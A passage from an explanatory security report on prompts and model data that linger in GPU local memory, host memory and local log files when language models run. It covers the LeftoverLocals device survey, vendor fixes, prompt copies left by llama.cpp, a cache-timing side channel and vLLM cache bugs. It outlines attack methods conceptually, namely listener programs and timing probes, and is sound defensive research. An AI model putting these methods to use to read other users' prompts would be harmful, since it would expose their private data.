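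### A survey of phones, laptops and graphics cards

Besides reading a chatbot's replies on a single graphics card, Sorensen and Khlaaf surveyed phones, tablets, laptops and desktop computers. One of their test programs repeatedly filled the GPU's local memory with the number 123, and the other repeatedly copied local memory without first writing to it. If the second program reliably found 123, the device leaked. They wrote versions for three GPU programming interfaces, Vulkan, OpenCL and Metal.

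The researchers reported the results to the vendors through the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. The table shows the vendors' responses as of February 2024.

| GPU vendor | Devices tested | Data found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Markers | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; the iPad no longer leaked in January 2024, but the MacBook did |
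| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Markers | Still investigating fixes |
| Qualcomm | Two Android phones | Markers | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Arm | Three Android devices | Other nonzero values | Said the values were not a leak |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Zeros | Released a fix in December 2023 for other GPUs |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Zeros | Said its devices were not affected |
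| Intel | One small desktop computer | Zeros | None |

The researchers give the total as 11 devices, but their tables list 14. They may have left out the three Arm devices.

A clean result on one device is weak evidence about a vendor's other products. The Motorola phone showed only zeros, but Google found the leak on other Imagination GPUs. The survey also included only one NVIDIA card and one Intel computer, neither of them a data center product. The clean NVIDIA result has some other support, because NVIDIA confirmed it and earlier studies had already alerted the company to similar leaks. The leaks on Apple, AMD and Qualcomm devices are more certain, because a listener is unlikely to find memory full of 123s by chance.

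A leaking device was not always easy to exploit. On phones, the researchers could not run the listener in the background, so it worked only when the two apps were side by side or when someone switched quickly between them. A listener running in a web browser read only zeros, even on devices that leaked to ordinary programs, because WebGPU, the browser's GPU interface, clears local memory before a program can read it. The researchers thought cloud companies were unlikely to let customers share a GPU in a way that exposed local memory, but could not confirm this.

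### Why a separate wipe leaves a gap

The obvious fix is to clear local memory after every kernel. Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, included code to do this on AMD GPUs, but it launched the wipe as a second kernel. A GPU takes kernels from a queue, and nothing kept these two together:

1. The chatbot's kernel finishes and leaves data in local memory.
2. Another program's kernel, already waiting in the queue, runs and copies the data.
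3. The wipe clears the memory too late.

Sorensen and Khlaaf observed leaks on two AMD GPUs using Mesa drivers, but they do not say whether the wipe was active in those tests. They argue that the GPU has to run the computation and the wipe as one step that no other kernel can interrupt.

Programmers can also protect their own data by writing zeros to local memory at the end of each kernel. The wipe is then part of the kernel, so there is no gap between the two. But a compiler may delete those writes because nothing in the program reads the zeros. Developers of a chatbot may also not know which kernels use local memory, since most of its GPU code comes from libraries they did not write.

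### AMD's fixes and later advisories

AMD took the longest of the three affected vendors to offer a fix. In January 2024, SecurityWeek's *AI Data Exposed to ‘LeftoverLocals’ Attack via Vulnerable AMD, Apple, Qualcomm GPUs* reported that AMD planned to release one in March, but the rollout began in May. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the Windows driver for the Radeon RX 7000 series, which includes the card used in the chatbot experiment, followed in June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure. In July 2025, AMD was still aiming to release the Windows fix for the RX 6000 series in October.

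Installing the new driver isn't enough to protect users, because an administrator also has to turn on the fix, which is the same optional mode that AMD offers against leaks from registers. The slowdown depends on how many programs would otherwise have run on the GPU at the same time. AMD says the mode clears registers but doesn't explicitly mention local memory, so it is unclear how the mode removes old data there.

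Newer notices show that incomplete clearing is still a problem. AMD's fix for the global memory leak it disclosed in 2025 reached some of its embedded processors only at the end of July that year. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that firmware on several Instinct data center GPUs did not properly clean up registers that virtual machines share. The flaw could give an administrator of one virtual machine access to another's registers, and a customer who rents a virtual machine is usually its administrator. AMD found the flaw itself and had released a fixed driver in June 2025, eleven months before announcing the flaw.

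NVD's *CVE-2026-0427 Detail* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies it as "Incomplete Cleanup" and rates its severity 4.6 out of 10. AMD does not say what data the registers could contain, so the flaw is not evidence that anyone could read a model or a prompt.

Two other notices from 2026 are less closely related. stack.watch's *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Race Condition Memory Leak (CVE-2026-24198)* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could leak sensitive memory, but does not specify whether that memory is leftover or live. In September, AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* reported that a request to clear GPU memory could crash the computer under some conditions. That flaw does not leak data, but it shows that memory-clearing code can have bugs.

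### Copies of prompts in host memory

A language model server holds each prompt as plain text in host memory before tokenizing it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* measured how much of this text llama.cpp's server leaves in memory. LLAnalyzer put a new random identifier in each prompt, checked that the identifier was not already in memory, and searched the server's memory for it after the reply.

Each request left 13 readable copies of its prompt in two runs with four users each, and 14 in a third run with one user.

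The researchers traced the copies with a debugger. The server copies the prompt when it reads the incoming request, when it inserts the text into the model's chat format, and when it prepares the request for the model. When a string outgrows its space, the program copies it to a larger one and releases the old space with the text still in it. The memory allocator keeps the released space for reuse without erasing it, much as PyTorch does with GPU memory.

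These copies also survive later requests. After twelve users had used the same server in turn, the researchers could still find prompts from eleven of them. With only twelve users, the 95% confidence interval for this share is 65% to 98.5%, so the exact rate on a busy server is uncertain.

The researchers then changed the server to clear its KV cache and some of the buffers that hold requests and replies.

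| | Original server | Server with clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose prompts remained | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 |
| Memory reported as recovered text | 10.8 MB | 3.35 MB |

The change removed 29% of the copies and 69% of the reported data, but it did not fully protect any of the eleven users. One surviving copy is enough to expose a prompt, and the original server left an average of ten copies for each of these users. If clearing caught each copy independently, it would need to catch about 93% of them to have an even chance of removing all ten:

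0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

The megabyte figures probably overstate the amount of text because, according to the paper's appendix, they count the size of the memory regions containing a match. They work out to about 98 KB per copy on the original server, far more than a typical prompt. The number of exposed users is therefore the more useful measure.

### What clearing costs

Clearing the KV cache had little effect on request times. The researchers timed 50 requests to each of four models with and without clearing. Average times ranged from 2.8 to 8.4 seconds, and clearing changed them by less than 0.6%, or at most 19 milliseconds. One model was slightly faster with clearing, so the differences are probably noise. They did not time the clearing of text buffers, but these are much smaller than the cache, and finding every copy is harder than clearing it.

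For many servers, the larger drawback of wiping each conversation as soon as it ends is losing data that later requests could reuse. When a new prompt opens with text already in the cache, the server can skip much of the work. In the same study, Gemma 4 E4B started its reply after 0.3 seconds with a cached opening and 3.0 seconds without one. The other three models took 20 to 47 milliseconds with a cached opening and roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds without.

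A user can exploit the same time difference by sending a guessed opening and inferring from the delay whether the server already has it in its cache. The researchers could tell cached from uncached openings perfectly for all four models, including over a real internet connection with a round trip of 78 milliseconds. This method can confirm a guess but does not return the text, because it never reads the leftover data directly.

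### Prompts on a server that uses a GPU

Moving work to the GPU does not remove the text from host memory, because the server still reads, formats and tokenizes the prompt on the host. When the researchers tested a server that ran partly on a GPU, the markers left by one request were still in host memory after the server had been idle for ten seconds. They did not test a model running entirely on a GPU, but a server would normally handle the text in the same way.

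The researchers found no markers after the server stopped, but this doesn't show that the data was gone. Stopping a program removes its link to the physical memory it used, but the bytes may remain there until Linux clears the memory for another program. Someone who copied all of host memory before then might still find the old text.

### Why text is easier to find than tensors

Plain text in host memory is often an easier target than tensors in GPU memory. The word "salary" takes up six bytes as ordinary text, and anyone can read it by opening a memory dump in a simple viewer. In the KV cache of Llama 3.1 8B, the same word is probably one token, stored as 128 KiB of numbers that are unreadable without the right model.

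Damage also matters less in text than in cached values. A wrong bit usually changes one letter, and half a sentence is still readable, but a missing block of cached values can prevent recovery of everything after it.

The main limit is access to the host's memory, which someone who can read only the GPU's memory cannot search. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* assumes that the attacker's program runs under the same user account as the server. But Ubuntu, the system used in these tests, does not by default let an ordinary program read the memory of a program it did not start, so an attacker would often need more privileges than the paper assumes.

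A bug in the server can remove this limit. The paper's bibliography lists a 2026 flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, that makes it read past the end of a buffer while processing a model file. If a server returns the extra data to the person who sent the file, that data could include old prompts left nearby in memory. The researchers counted 32,723 Ollama servers reachable from the internet in July 2026, but did not test whether any had the flaw or leaked prompts.

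### What local programs write to disk

Some programs save prompts to files, where they outlast data in memory. The researchers found their markers in a log kept by LM Studio, another program for running models locally, days after the original requests. The copy they tested logged sensitive data by default. After they turned that setting off and restarted the program, they found no markers in its files.

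Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, ran the same ten prompts through LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp on Windows and Linux, shut each computer down and searched its disk:

| Program | Prompts recovered from disk | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | 10 of 10 | All recovered |
| Ollama, command line | 10 of 10 | Not in the history file |
| llama.cpp, interactive mode | 0 of 10 | No chat history file |

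LM Studio keeps whole conversations in its own files by design, which explains the perfect score. Murtuza also notes that it can keep text from uploaded documents after the user deletes the originals. Murtuza argues that a copy of the computer's memory may be the only way to recover a prompt from llama.cpp's interactive mode.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* reports finding no prompts in Ollama's files, which seems to contradict Murtuza. The difference probably comes from how the prompts reached Ollama. Murtuza found that Ollama records what a user types at the command line but not what another program sends to it. The later study's test prompts may have come from another program, though this is not explicit in the paper.

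### Cache errors in vLLM and SGLang

The closest evidence of leftover tensors in widely used server software comes from KVGuard, the checking tool that Cheong and colleagues tested on vLLM and SGLang. KVGuard reproduced the 29 known bugs and found eight new ones, including another case of a server reading cache entries it had not yet written. An older vLLM bug of a different kind made the server access other requests' blocks 276 times in one run, and 30 of 64 replies differed from those of the corrected version. Most of the older bugs had no visible effect in the tests, and the researchers do not report recovering readable text from any of them. A model that reads another user's cached values could in principle repeat some of their text. This happened when one user restored another's complete saved conversation and asked the model to continue it, but a stray block mixed into an unrelated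 conversation is more likely to produce a wrong answer. KVGuard is meant for testing, and it detects these errors but does not erase old data. It slowed text generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang with a 14-billion-parameter model, but made a small model several times slower.

### Evidence of real thefts

None of these studies or advisories reports a real theft of weights or prompts from leftover accelerator memory. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment of AMD's 2026 register flaw by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". The assessment covers only that flaw, and such assessments depend on someone having noticed an attack.

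An attack on leftover GPU memory would be hard to notice. Sorensen and Khlaaf point out that GPUs neither check nor log reads of uninitialized local memory. Their listener program had almost no visible effect on the computer's speed, and systems usually do not keep a copy of the GPU code a program has run. The attack also leaves the victim's data in place.

A simple calculation shows how little the lack of reports proves. Suppose that 20 such thefts had taken place and that each had a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be

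0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

If half of all thefts became public, the chance would be about one in a million. The 1% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

There are other reasons to think such thefts are rare. The attacker usually has to run a program on the same GPU while the victim is using it. Many models that people run on shared or personal computers are free to download, so their weights are not worth stealing. Prompts are more valuable, but an attacker who already has access to someone's computer can often find them much more easily in a log or chat file.
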